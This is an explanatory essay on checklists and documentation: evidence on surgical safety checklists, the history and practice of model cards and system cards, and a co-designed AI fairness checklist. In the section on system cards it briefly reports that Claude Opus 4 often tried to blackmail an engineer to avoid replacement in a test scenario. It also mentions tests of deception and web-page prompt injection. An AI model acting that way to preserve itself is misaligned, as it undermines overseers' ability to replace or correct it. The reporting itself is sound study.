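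Britain, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines had already set up national checklist programmes when the results came out in January 2009, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). Gawande said that there should be "no time wasted" in introducing checklists, and WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year. This rapid adoption made the checklist's benefits harder to test, because once a country requires it everywhere, researchers there have no hospitals without it to use as a comparison.

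### Ontario: a whole province

From July 2010, Ontario made hospitals publish how often they used a surgical checklist. Most adopted a Canadian version of the WHO list. Urbach and colleagues compared operations at each hospital during two three-month periods, one ending three months before the hospital adopted its checklist and the other starting three months after. They took the outcomes from the health system's administrative records.

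Deaths fell by about 6 for every 10,000 operations, a change too small to distinguish from chance, though the checklist may still have had an effect. Adjusted for differences between the patients, the results were compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise. That range includes a modest benefit but not the near-halving of deaths in the first study.

The Ontario study also compared results before and after the checklist was introduced, so it has the same basic weakness as the first study. But surgical results tend to improve over time, which would normally make a new checklist look more effective than it is. The Ontario study's advantage is that it covered almost every hospital in the province, rather than eight that had volunteered. It was less good at detecting complications, because administrative records miss many of them and about three-fifths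 of the patients went home on the day of surgery. Such patients are less likely to have serious complications.

Supporters of the checklist, including people who had helped introduce it across Canada, objected to the study in a reply published by Longwoods. They wrote that the study's methods and conclusions troubled them, and that they feared publishing it might harm patients. Few of the people who knew the checklist well enough to criticise the study were neutral about it, though that doesn't make their objections wrong.

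### Norway: a randomised order

An ordinary randomised trial would give the checklist to some patients and not to others. This is difficult because surgical staff move between rooms and patients, and cannot forget the checklist when they treat somebody in the comparison group. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (2016), a review of 25 studies, includes a randomised trial of 700 patients in India.

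Haugen and colleagues avoided some of this with a "stepped-wedge" design, in which every group eventually gets the checklist, in an order drawn by lot. Five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals started without the checklist. After three months the first specialty adopted it, and the others followed at intervals of three to four weeks. During the rollout, some specialties had the checklist while others were still waiting for it. If complications had been falling everywhere for some unrelated reason, they should have fallen in the waiting specialties too.

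Complications fell sharply and patients went home almost a day earlier on average. Deaths fell in the smaller hospital, from 1.9 to 0.2 per cent, but barely changed in the larger one. The reviewers of the 25 studies criticised the trial because its two groups of patients were unequal and because it left out operations in which teams had not followed the checklist.

Both criticisms have some merit. The share of orthopaedic operations rose from a third without the checklist to more than half with it, and orthopaedic patients had far fewer complications than heart and chest patients. But Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, age, general health and urgency, and still found that the odds of a complication were about twice as high without the checklist. The 11.5 per cent figure covers only the 73 per cent of operations in which the team completed all three parts of the checklist. Teams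 may well skip it when a case is urgent or going badly, so leaving those cases out could make the checklist look more effective than it is. But the paper also gives the rate for all 3,083 operations after the checklist was introduced, which is only slightly higher at 12.4 per cent.

A more serious limit is that the researchers randomised only five groups. With so few, some other change in one department could coincide with the checklist's introduction. Haugen and colleagues also did not calculate how similar patients within a specialty were, so the results are probably less precise than they appear. The trial is still better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. It supports a real effect on complications but does not settle whether the checklist reduces deaths.

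### Why the results disagree

Urbach's team later wrote an article for hospital managers, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada: Overpromised or Underdelivered?* (2014). Either the early studies exaggerated what a checklist can do, or hospitals in Ontario didn't really use it.

Published studies are likely to exaggerate the checklist's benefits. Thousands of hospitals have introduced it, and those where complications happened to fall by chance are more likely to publish. The wider literature does little to correct this bias. All 13 studies in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024) used whatever patients were conveniently available, and most were before-and-after comparisons or followed groups of patients without randomising them. The review of 25 studies found mixed results, often within a single hospital system. In one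 American study, infections after bowel surgery halved while deaths did not change.

Newer reviews have not resolved the matter. *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery* (2026) links checklists to fewer complications and deaths, but it is a narrative review, which summarises selected papers without pooling their data. *Implementation of Surgical Safety Checklists in Orthopaedic Surgery* (2025), also a narrative review, focuses on whether staff comply and what stops them.

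The other explanation is that hospitals may have used the checklist less often than they reported. Ontario's hospitals supplied their own compliance figures, and after June 2010 the provincial total never fell below 98 per cent. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted such figures in the editorial that accompanied the Ontario study. The Hospitalist published an article drawn from the editorial under the title *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*.

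Researchers who checked compliance for themselves have found large gaps. In *Implementing a surgical checklist*, Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations on children at a hospital that had recorded full compliance with the part of the checklist before the first cut, and saw no team carry out every item. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist for only 39 per cent of operations after it became compulsory. More recently, in *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (2026), auditors at a neurosurgical centre in Nepal found that staff had not filled in the form for 38 per cent of emergency operations, and that teams had held the pause before the first cut in only 67 per cent.

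At the Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell by about three-quarters among patients whose checklist was complete, and did not fall among the rest. This difference is probably misleading as evidence for completing the checklist, because staff don't stop to finish a form when a patient is bleeding to death. Urbach and colleagues thought that such selection explained much of the difference.

Poor use is also too convenient an explanation unless someone has measured it, because supporters could use it to dismiss any disappointing result. Some of Ontario's data fit the explanation badly. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 had used training or a special programme to introduce the checklist, and hospitals that adopted it early, which were presumably keener, did no better than those that waited. But the province required no formal team training, and apart from the WHO study, the studies that found large effects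 had combined the checklist with extensive training or used a much longer list that followed patients from admission to discharge.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The first study seems to have overstated the effect on deaths, and a checklist that hospitals adopt because they must report on it seems to achieve little. The results from Norway suggest that a checklist can prevent complications when teams mostly use it. To determine more exactly how much each explanation matters, researchers would need a large randomised trial in which observers, rather than the hospitals, recorded what the teams did.

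### What happened in Michigan

The best-known success for a medical checklist came from intensive care. In 2003 Peter Pronovost, a specialist at Johns Hopkins University, began working with more than a hundred intensive-care units, most of them in Michigan, to reduce infections from catheters in large veins. The checklist's five steps were washing hands, cleaning the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, using full sterile coverings, avoiding the groin if possible, and removing catheters the patient no longer needed. Within 18 months, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use, a result quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*.

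Journalists credited the list, but Pronovost did not think it was the full explanation. *Reality check for checklists* (2009), which he wrote with the sociologist Charles Bosk and other colleagues, argued that it is a mistake to expect a technical fix to solve a social problem. Doctors already knew that they should wash their hands, but they needed a reason to do it every time and colleagues who would object if they did not.

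*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods et al., 2011) tried to explain why the programme worked. Units joined partly because others had, and then shared their experience through a network. The programme persuaded staff that these infections were preventable, when many had thought them an unavoidable part of intensive care. Each unit regularly received its own infection figures, which made a bad month hard to ignore. Nurses had the authority to stop a doctor who skipped a step, unless the patient needed the catheter urgently. A hospital that adopted only the checklist would have missed most of these features.

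The account is persuasive, but Dixon-Woods and colleagues developed it after the programme had succeeded, and the programme had no comparison group. It therefore cannot show which of these elements mattered most, or whether a cheaper programme would have worked as well.

### When a checklist helps

None of these studies varied the design of the checklist or the setting in which it was used, so any rules for when to use one are inferences. Still, the cases suggest four conditions for using one.

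People using a checklist need to already know how to do what is on it. An anaesthetist who reads "antibiotics within the past hour" knows which drug to give and why, and may only have forgotten, so the item works as a reminder of a procedure backed by decades of research. Asking a surgeon to mention critical steps is different, because an empty answer completes the item just as a thoughtful one does. Such prompts can still be worth having, but a completed form is almost no evidence of whether they worked.

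The work also needs a fixed moment when people can stop and go through the checklist. Takeoff and the first incision are both hard to reverse and easy to anticipate, and the people who need to speak are already in the same place. Emergency surgery has the same moment but less time before it, which may be why the teams in Nepal so often left the form blank. Many kinds of office work have no such moment, which is a problem for checklists meant for teams that build AI systems.

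The Harvard School of Public Health's *Hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications* quotes Gawande as saying that medical checklists must be short, extremely simple and carefully tested in practice. Every drafter will know of another item that could save someone, but a tired team will rush through a longer list. Degani and Wiener advise putting the critical items near the top, which at least limits the harm when a team doesn't finish.

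Finally, even junior staff must be able to stop the work when an item fails. If a nurse notices that the antibiotics are late but the surgeon can start cutting anyway, the checklist has recorded the mistake without preventing it. In Michigan, nurses could use this authority against senior doctors only after hospital leaders backed them. A ministry can require hospitals to report checklist use, as Ontario's did, but it is much harder to make surgeons listen when a nurse objects.

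## Model cards, from a research proposal to a routine document

A model card is a short structured document in which developers report what a model is for, how well it did in tests and where people should not use it. They usually write it when the model is finished and publish the two together. Unlike the Michigan programme, a model card gives nobody the power to stop unsafe work. Nobody has to read the card, and the model runs even if the card is incomplete. Developers have nonetheless published well over a million of them.

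Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google.

### Errors hidden by an average

Developers often sum up a model's performance in one figure, such as the share of test cases it gets right, and that figure can hide serious failures. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face-recognition software did not detect her face. She and Timnit Gebru, who later worked on the model card proposal, then tested commercial programs that classify faces by gender. *Gender Shades* (2018) reported error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

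Other industries had already faced this problem. Car makers began using crash-test dummies with typical female proportions only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration started requiring drug companies to break down trial results by age, race and gender.

An invented example shows how an average hides a failure. Suppose a developer tests a smile detector on 1,000 photographs.

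| Group | Photographs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 450 | 9 | 2% |
| Younger men | 450 | 9 | 2% |
| Older women | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Older men | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 35 | 3.5% |

The detector is right 96.5 per cent of the time, but it is wrong about almost a third of the older men. To find this fault, the developer has to break down the errors by age and sex together. A breakdown by sex alone would barely show it, because the error rate for all men is 4.8 per cent. A breakdown by age alone gives an error rate of 17 per cent for older people, which makes the detector look much worse for older women than it is.

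Mitchell and colleagues call this an intersectional analysis, after the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's work on discrimination. One of her examples is a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of refusing to hire them. The judges pointed out that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories, but they missed that the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men.

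A developer who looks only at the average also has little reason to fix the fault, since removing every error on older men would raise overall accuracy only from 96.5 to 98 per cent. But with only 50 photographs, 15 errors are compatible with a true error rate anywhere between about 19 and 44 per cent, so Mitchell and colleagues also ask developers to give confidence intervals.

The kind of error matters too. Suppose 20 of the 50 older men are smiling, and the detector misses 3 of them but also labels 12 unsmiling men as smiling. It then labels 29 men as smiling, and 41 per cent of those labels are wrong, a share called the false discovery rate. A rate this high may not matter in an app that picks out cheerful holiday photographs, but it would in software a shop used to judge customer satisfaction.

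### The nine sections

The template has nine headings, most with prompts under them. Mitchell and colleagues wanted a completed card to fit on one or two pages, and they filled in two as examples, including one for an actual smile detector.

| Section | What the developer reports | The smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who made the model, when, which version and what type | Google and University of Toronto, 2018, version 1, a neural network |
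| Intended use | Uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | Adding cartoon smiles to pictures; not for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that could affect performance | Tested for age and gender; skin type, camera and lighting may also matter |
| Metrics | Which measures of performance, and why | Four error rates |
| Evaluation data | What the developer tested the model on | Part of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
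| Training data | What the model learned from, as far as the developer can disclose it | Another part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | Charts of each error rate by age and gender |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps taken to reduce them | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Anything else a user should know | No results by race or skin type; only two gender categories |

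The charts for the real detector showed a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for other groups. The second card described a program that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some users had already noticed. Version 5 treated these sentences much more evenly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers might catch such faults earlier if they wrote a card for every release.

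The template leaves the hardest decisions to the developer. Researchers had proposed several definitions of fairness, many of which amount to making a particular error rate equal across groups, and the template doesn't specify which to use. It also can't specify which groups to test, because that depends on where people will use the model. Instead, the developer lists the factors likely to matter and the factors tested, and explains any difference. There is no passing score. Filling in a card well therefore takes much the same expertise as testing the model properly without one.

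Mitchell and colleagues did not report having anyone else try the template, and they left the question of how readers interpret a card to later research. *Molecular Cloning*, by contrast, was written by people who could watch novices struggle with the draft.

Gebru and others had already proposed a companion document in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). They took the idea from the electronics industry, where each component comes with a sheet listing its performance under different test conditions. According to *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), a datasheet describes a dataset's characteristics, how its makers collected and processed it, and what they made it for. Developers can train many models on one dataset, so they can all learn of a fault from a single datasheet.

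### What developers write in their cards

Most model cards are on Hugging Face, a website where people share models for others to download and adapt. Mitchell later joined the company that runs it, and the company built model cards into the site. A card on Hugging Face is the text file displayed on the model's page, with a header for details such as the licence. The company supplies a template, but developers can delete it or leave it empty.

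In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 model cards. Developers had filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined all 1.86 million models then on the site and found cards for 67 per cent of them. The median card had 238 words, and the shortest had 11 characters. By December 2025 the site had 2.3 million models. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), two researchers at NIST, report in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* that about a third still had no card. The number of models without one had grown from roughly 610,000 to 750,000.

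These counts treat any text file as a card, so they are weak evidence of quality. Bajcsy and Keyrouz discarded 14 files in which developers had apparently uploaded the model by mistake. They also list the most common words in the remaining 1.58 million cards, leaving out words such as "the". The top two are "information" and "needed", and "optional" comes fourth. Hugging Face's template fills its blanks with the phrase "More Information Needed" and labels some headings "optional". The most likely explanation is that many cards are templates that nobody filled in.

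Laufer and colleagues also traced which models developers had adapted from others. With each round of adaptation, cards tend to get shorter and contain more template and software-generated text. A short card can be reasonable if the original model's card covers the rest. But adapting a model can change how it behaves, and then the original test results may no longer apply.

For *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) read the cards of 500 models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Four people independently checked 39 items in every card. They found nothing about bias, risks or limitations in 96 per cent of the cards, nothing about uses to avoid in 99 per cent, and nothing about the training data in 68 per cent. For 23 per cent of the models, they could not tell which output meant "positive".

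In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. All but two had a card, and 75 per cent had documentation that mentioned safety in some form. But Chae and colleagues detected safety content by searching for keywords, so a card that says a model "may generate harmful content" counts even if nobody tested for it. The percentages also overstate what a typical user encounters, because the 100 most popular models account for nearly all downloads and most of the 500 have hardly any users.

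Disclaimers are one of the main complaints about model cards. Many cards do not describe how the developer tested the model, what went wrong or which kinds of attack defeat its safeguards, so a company building on the model cannot repeat the test or plan for the failure. Cards also seldom disclose that the developer trained the model on another model's output, so a company that downloads it cannot tell where its tendency to refuse or comply came from. The amount of safety information in a card depends mostly on the developer. Cards from Meta and Google contain more safety keywords than those for Alibaba's Qwen models.

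*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compares practice with what ethicists and regulators ask for. It lists 43 things a developer might be expected to explain, compiled from 26 guidelines, three documentation templates, three earlier studies and ten published cards. The 2018 template covers 20 of them. Five cards that earlier studies had praised cover 13 between them, and five cards of currently popular models cover 11. Nearly all ten cards describe the model's training, performance and intended uses, but none explains how the developer checked the output for bias.

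The total of 43 is a demanding standard. It gives measured performance the same weight as having a procedure for liability claims, and a form with 43 headings would probably get even more blank answers. The missing information on bias is harder to excuse, because Mitchell and colleagues designed the card around results for different groups. Developers have widely adopted the format but rarely report those results.

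### Whether documentation makes a difference

A user cannot infer much about a model's quality from a thorough card. Kadasi and colleagues ran the 500 models on three standard sets of texts and compared the scores with how complete the cards were. The correlation never exceeded 0.23, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

The correlation between complete cards and downloads was much higher, at 0.62. Other studies of popularity seem to conflict. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most downloaded tenth of 66,909 models with the bottom four-fifths. The popular models' cards had a median of 451 words, against 234 for the others, and contained more example code and more links to papers. Bajcsy and Keyrouz scored cards by how many words they shared with a draft NIST template. They found a modest correlation with downloads in two small samples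 that covered a wide range of models, but none among 39 of the most popular models. Chae and colleagues found no relation between downloads and safety keywords within their top 500.

These results are compatible. Across all of Hugging Face, widely used models tend to have longer cards than obscure ones, but among models that are already popular, documentation does not seem to vary with popularity. The studies also count different things, and a card can be long because it explains how to install the model.

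These comparisons cannot show that a good card attracts users. Popular models often come from organisations with staff to write documentation, and a developer whose model becomes popular has more reason to improve its card. To address this, Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads then rose somewhat, but the sample was small, and downloads are a poor measure of safety. Cards were meant to help people avoid using a model where it performs badly. No study here measured whether people who read a card make better choices than people who never saw one, though researchers could test this much more easily than a surgical checklist.

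### Cards written by language models

Many developers find documentation tedious, so researchers have tried using language models to write it. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) gave a language model the files and research papers belonging to 48 models and asked it to fill in the 2018 template, with two added sections. When they checked the 48 cards, 26 were entirely correct, and the rest typically had one inaccurate section. The generated text differed most from the human version in sections that call for judgement, such as caveats and recommendations.

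These 48 models were favourable cases. Toma and colleagues chose them from the thousand most popular models on Hugging Face, keeping only those with cards of at least 1,000 words. The quality of a generated card depended heavily on whether the model had a research paper, and a neglected model with no card is less likely to have a paper.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *MetaGAI*, from 2,541 sets of papers, code and web pages. They found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the sources. While preparing the test, they had three small language models draft each card separately. The drafts agreed closely on ethical considerations, mostly because the sources contained little about them.

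Software is useful for tidying up existing model cards. When Toma and colleagues had a language model rearrange cards under standard headings, it misplaced very little and lost only a few details. But a language model that only reads the developer's files cannot report an error rate for older men if nobody measured one. The 2018 proposal was partly meant to get developers to run such tests, and a generated card can look complete even if they never ran them.

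### System cards

The largest AI companies now publish system cards, long safety and capability reports that accompany major models. Zhang and colleagues describe the system card as a further stage in the development of documentation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, has 60 pages, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, has 120.

The opening pages of the Anthropic document cover several of the original headings, including training data and permitted uses. Most of the rest covers subjects for which the 2018 template had no heading. Anthropic tested whether the models refuse harmful requests, whether malicious text on a web page can take control of a model operating a computer, whether the models deceive people or resist being replaced, and whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. The document also has a section on the possible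 welfare of Opus 4 and a short section on bias.

The change is partly due to differences in the models. A smile detector does one task, so its developer can measure its error rate and break it down by group. A general-purpose model answers questions, writes software and operates other programs, so it has no single error rate. Its possible harms are also larger, and some could affect people who never use it.

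System cards are less promotional than one might expect of documents that companies publish about their own models. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer in an invented scenario where the model had access to emails showing that he planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model's card also includes an outside organisation's advice not to release an early version. A company that only wanted to impress customers would probably have left both out. But Anthropic chose most of the tests and decided what to publish, and few people just choosing a model will read the card's 120 pages.

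### Official forms

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains a Model Documentation Form. Companies that sign the code agree to fill in the form and keep it up to date. The form covers the model's architecture and size, the kinds of input and output it handles, its licence and intended uses, how the company trained it and on what data, and how much computing power and energy the training took.

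Unlike a model card, the completed form need not be public. Companies that build products on the model can see some of the entries, while others are available only to the EU's AI Office or national authorities, on request. The form has an entry for how the company looked for bias in its data but none for test results by group. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the law. The form will therefore add little documentation for the hundreds of thousands of models on Hugging Face that have none.

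In the United States, NIST has been preparing a standard for documenting datasets and models. It calls the text a "zero draft", meaning a draft that gives a standards committee something to start from. A consortium of outside organisations convened by NIST contributed to the draft, and NIST plans to pass it to the International Organization for Standardization. The September 2025 version is an extended outline with one template for datasets and another for models, and its appendices have much longer lists of headings. Bajcsy and Keyrouz were still working from that version in their April 2026 paper.

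Their paper proposes a way to keep such a template current, since formal standards take years to develop and AI practice changes in months. People would regularly compare the template with the cards developers upload and revise it where the two differ. This would help with technical details, such as the number formats developers use in training. But it could do harm if the revisers treated common practice as good practice. Most developers say nothing about limitations, so a template that followed them would eventually drop the limitations heading.

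Bajcsy and Keyrouz list 28 words from the NIST draft that, they report, appear in none of the 1.58 million model cards. The list includes "reliability" and "robustness", but also "available" and "number". It is hard to believe that no developer has written that a model is available, so the result more likely reflects a text-processing error than what developers neglect.

### What a self-reported card is worth

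Model cards are open to the criticism that developers are assessing their own work. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged this when they proposed the cards. They wrote that a card's accuracy and usefulness depend on its creators' honesty, that standardisation was unlikely to prevent misleading cards in the near term, and that cards should be used alongside outside audits and adversarial testing. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that many developers see the card as a marketing tool. They did not interview any developers, but the ten cards they read are consistent with this suspicion, since they describe capabilities in detail and risks only briefly.

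Defenders of model cards reply that outsiders can check published claims. Kadasi and colleagues tried to do this and concluded that 88 per cent of developers overstated their models' performance, but their evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. About 60 per cent of the cards gave no score at all, and almost none identified the test data, so the researchers had to compare the remaining scores with results on different texts. Models commonly do worse on unfamiliar texts, even when the developer has reported the original result honestly.

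The attempt shows that people can check a card only where it makes specific claims. If a model is free to download, a stranger can check in an afternoon whether it scored 0.74 on a named public dataset, given the version and settings. Nobody can verify or disprove a statement that a model "may reflect biases in the training data". The defence therefore works for the specific parts of a card, which developers most often leave out.

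Outsiders can check a claim in a model card only if the claim is precise and they have access to the model. Hugging Face gives them access, but the cards there usually lack precise claims. System cards tend to be more precise, but the companies that publish them mostly keep the models' parameters private, and outsiders can rarely repeat the tests on the same version under the same conditions. Under the EU code, an official can demand information that a company would never put in a public card, but the researchers and journalists most likely to find a mistake in the company's form may never see it.

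## A fairness checklist designed with the people who would use it

By 2019, researchers had counted 84 published sets of principles for ethical AI, which largely agreed on values such as fairness and transparency. These did not help product teams much, because an engineer cannot tell from a principle of fairness which data to collect or whether to delay a launch. Researchers had also written software that compares error rates between groups, and model cards were meant to report such comparisons. But when Kenneth Holstein and colleagues (2019) studied people at technology companies, those working on products such as chatbots, search engines and automated essay marking felt that a gap in error rates did not capture fairness. Michael Veale and colleagues found a similar mismatch between researchers' definitions and the assumptions of public-sector staff.

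Several organisations tried to close the gap with checklists, but few seem to have designed them with the intended users. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes a fairness checklist developed with 48 practitioners. Madaio was a summer intern at Microsoft Research, where his three co-authors worked.

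### From the first draft to the final checklist

The participants came from 12 technology companies and worked on 37 products, services or consulting projects. Fifteen were product or programme managers and 13 were data scientists or machine-learning engineers. The rest included designers, software engineers and consultants. The researchers recruited them through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, which probably attracted people who already cared about fairness.

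The study began with 14 interviews about how participants dealt with fairness problems and what they would want from a checklist. The researchers showed them a surgical checklist but no AI checklist. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some colleagues wrote a first draft, using existing checklists and earlier research. The draft had six stages, each with six to 14 items.

Two rounds of 90-minute workshops followed. In the first, 19 people in eight workshops went through the whole draft. They stuck notes beside items they wanted to change, add or remove, and put coloured dots on items that would be especially easy or difficult for their teams. The researchers revised the draft and turned participants' comments into storyboards showing a team using the checklist well or badly. In the second round, 21 people, nearly all in one-person sessions, commented on the new draft and the storyboards,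 then drew storyboards of their own.

The final version kept the six stages and suggested when a team could work through each. Participants had insisted that a checklist fit their existing routines. Most could name meetings at which work already paused, though no pause in AI development is as clear-cut as the minute before the first incision in surgery.

| Stage | Suggested moments | Main work |
|---|---|---|
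| Envision | Planning meetings, decisions to approve a product | Describe the system's purpose, the people it affects and the harm it could do |
| Define | Specification and design reviews | Choose the architecture, the datasets and the criteria for fairness |
| Prototype | Go/no-go discussions, code reviews | Build a trial version, document it, check it against the criteria and try it with users |
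| Build | The same, plus reviews before shipping | Repeat the checks on the production version |
| Launch | Final review before launch, code reviews | Compare the system on public benchmarks; set up procedures for complaints and shutdown |
| Evolve | Regular product reviews, code reviews | Monitor how people use the system, whether it still meets the criteria and what people complain about |

Most participants thought it would be difficult to consult the people a system affects, because they lacked the resources or the methods. Several said their teams monitored things like speed and revenue after launch, but not fairness. The researchers still included items on consultation and fairness monitoring, partly to help teams push their organisations to change. That choice is defensible, but it means parts of the checklist describe work many of its users could not yet do.

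### Items meant to start a discussion

Most earlier AI checklists consisted of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a process for assessing risks. Madaio and colleagues thought these made complicated decisions look like simple compliance. People disagree about what fairness means, and there may be no agreed set of actions that would achieve it. The researchers preferred the model of structural engineering, where checklists are used to confirm that the right people have met and discussed a project's risks. They acknowledge that there is little research on whether those checklists work, and that most of it uses simulations. The trials of the surgical checklist also could not isolate the effect of its discussion items.

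Madaio and colleagues published the final version as *AI Fairness Checklist*. It runs to six pages, including a one-page introduction, and has 25 numbered headings. According to its instructions, completing the checklist will not guarantee fairness, and teams should change the items to suit their work.

Item 1.1.b, from the Envision stage, begins "Scrutinize resulting system vision for potential fairness-related harms to stakeholder groups". One of its prompts is to consider "who the system will give power to and who it will take power from". A team building software to rank job applicants might realise here that rejected applicants would have no way to challenge a score. A team can't answer this prompt with "yes" or by running a test, so its members have to discuss it. But the item doesn't specify who should take part or what counts as an adequate answer, so a team of like-minded engineers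 could talk for five minutes, find no harms and move on.

Item 3.3.b, from the Prototype stage, is closer to a pass mark: "If system prototype fails to satisfy fairness criteria, revise system accordingly". If revision is impossible, the team should document why and consider abandoning the project. But the team itself chose those criteria at the Define stage, and how far the system may deviate from them. Some participants had worried about fixed thresholds, because teams could meet them without making a system fairer. A team that sets its own threshold can game it even more easily. The makers of the hypothetical smile detector could have decided in advance that its error rate for older men was acceptable. The introduction advises teams to document their priorities and trade-offs. If the makers did so, a colleague could find the decision later and object.

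The phrase "consider aborting development" appears 12 times in the checklist, but no item gives anyone the authority to abort, whereas the nurses in Michigan could stop a doctor themselves. Under item 1.3, the team should report certain potential harms to leadership, which leaves the decision with senior managers.

### What the participants worried about

Fairness work at these companies mostly depended on a few committed individuals. Teams often found problems by chance, or because two people who cared about them happened to sit near each other. One participant said that without an official point to speak up, "you can only do it by being this annoying squeaky wheel". Some feared that raising concerns would damage their careers. One had watched senior employees tell a room of junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about the consequences, which is easier to say from a senior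 position. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) also found that people went beyond their job descriptions to explain fairness to colleagues in other roles and agree with them on how to evaluate it.

Participants hoped a checklist would make it easier to speak up, since a person who raises a required item is less likely to seem obstructive. One had seen this happen with accessibility for disabled users, where teams used to release products despite problems but later held them back. Many participants thought fairness would get the same treatment only if senior managers made it a priority.

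Participants also worried about time. "I get paid to go fast," said one, whose competitors worked to a weekly schedule. Another explained that when a team has too much to do, it first drops whatever is not part of an official process. Some therefore wanted leaders to include fairness in the measures they use to judge teams. One suggested a quarterly report that would mark every product manager green, yellow or red.

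Others feared that such reporting would replace judgement with procedure. One participant said that product managers already had incentives to look as if they had done the right thing, and that "highly procedural processes" lead to "really procedural understandings of fairness". Another remembered colleagues who had ticked off every item on a software security checklist and wrongly assumed that their product was secure. A team that has to report on fairness will find time for it, but it also has a reason to report success, as Ontario's hospitals did with the surgical checklist. Madaio and colleagues recommend support from leaders and warn against treating the checklist as a compliance exercise, but they do not show how a large company could have that support without the compliance exercise.

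The study recorded what people thought of a checklist that no team had yet tried on a project, and the researchers planned pilot studies. In a later interview study, *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021), practitioners again wanted their organisations to provide guidance and resources, this time for comparing a system's performance across groups. Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) then examined how practitioners adapt a fairness checklist to their circumstances, since general-purpose resources can be too vague to use.

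### Who is supposed to use an ethics toolkit

Madaio also questioned the whole approach in *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2022). The three researchers read 27 AI ethics toolkits, a term they used broadly for software, worksheets, cards, guides and checklists. They wanted to know whom the makers expected to do ethical work and what the makers thought it involved.

They searched in May and June 2021, following references in research papers and typing phrases such as "AI ethics toolkit" into Google, as a practitioner might. They found 57 candidate toolkits and excluded 30, including classroom materials, pages that gave information but recommended no actions, and toolkits that hardly anyone seemed to use. They chose the remaining 27 for variety, so these are not a representative sample. Technology companies produced or helped produce 16 of them, and 11 included open-source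 code. The set also included Google's model cards.

Most toolkits were for technical staff, especially developers and data scientists. The toolkits' makers tended to assume these people could change the design. The documentation for Deon, a program that generates ethics checklists, refers to "developers that have influence over how data science gets done". Few of the people in the 2020 study described having that much influence.

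Wong and colleagues found that the toolkits offered little help with non-technical work. Many urged users to consult the people a system would affect, but gave few instructions for finding them or handling disagreements with them. The Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit, written mainly for governments, called for "power-aware" engagement with communities without explaining what to do about differences in power. A set of cards from the design firm IDEO recommended that any team member should be able to pause the work, but the cards cannot give a junior employee the authority to do so. Only one of the 27, the Design Ethically toolkit, had resources to help employees organise for more say in their companies. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit was unusual because it was for outsiders, giving community groups questions to ask officials and the companies that sell them systems.

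The paper takes its title from James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, a book about governments that simplify local practices to make them easier to administer. Wong and colleagues argue that toolkits carry a similar risk, because makers have to strip out local detail so that anyone can use a toolkit, and practitioners may then overlook ethical problems it doesn't cover. They recommend that toolkits support non-technical work, help users consult people from other backgrounds, and treat ethics as a matter for collective action, which could include unions and walkouts. *The ethico-politics of design toolkits* also concludes that most toolkits treat ethics too narrowly to bring about much change.

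The 2020 checklist avoids some of these faults. It prompts teams to ask who gains and loses power, and whether the system should exist. But it too recommends consultation at several stages without providing a method, and it relies on teams being free to stop their own projects.

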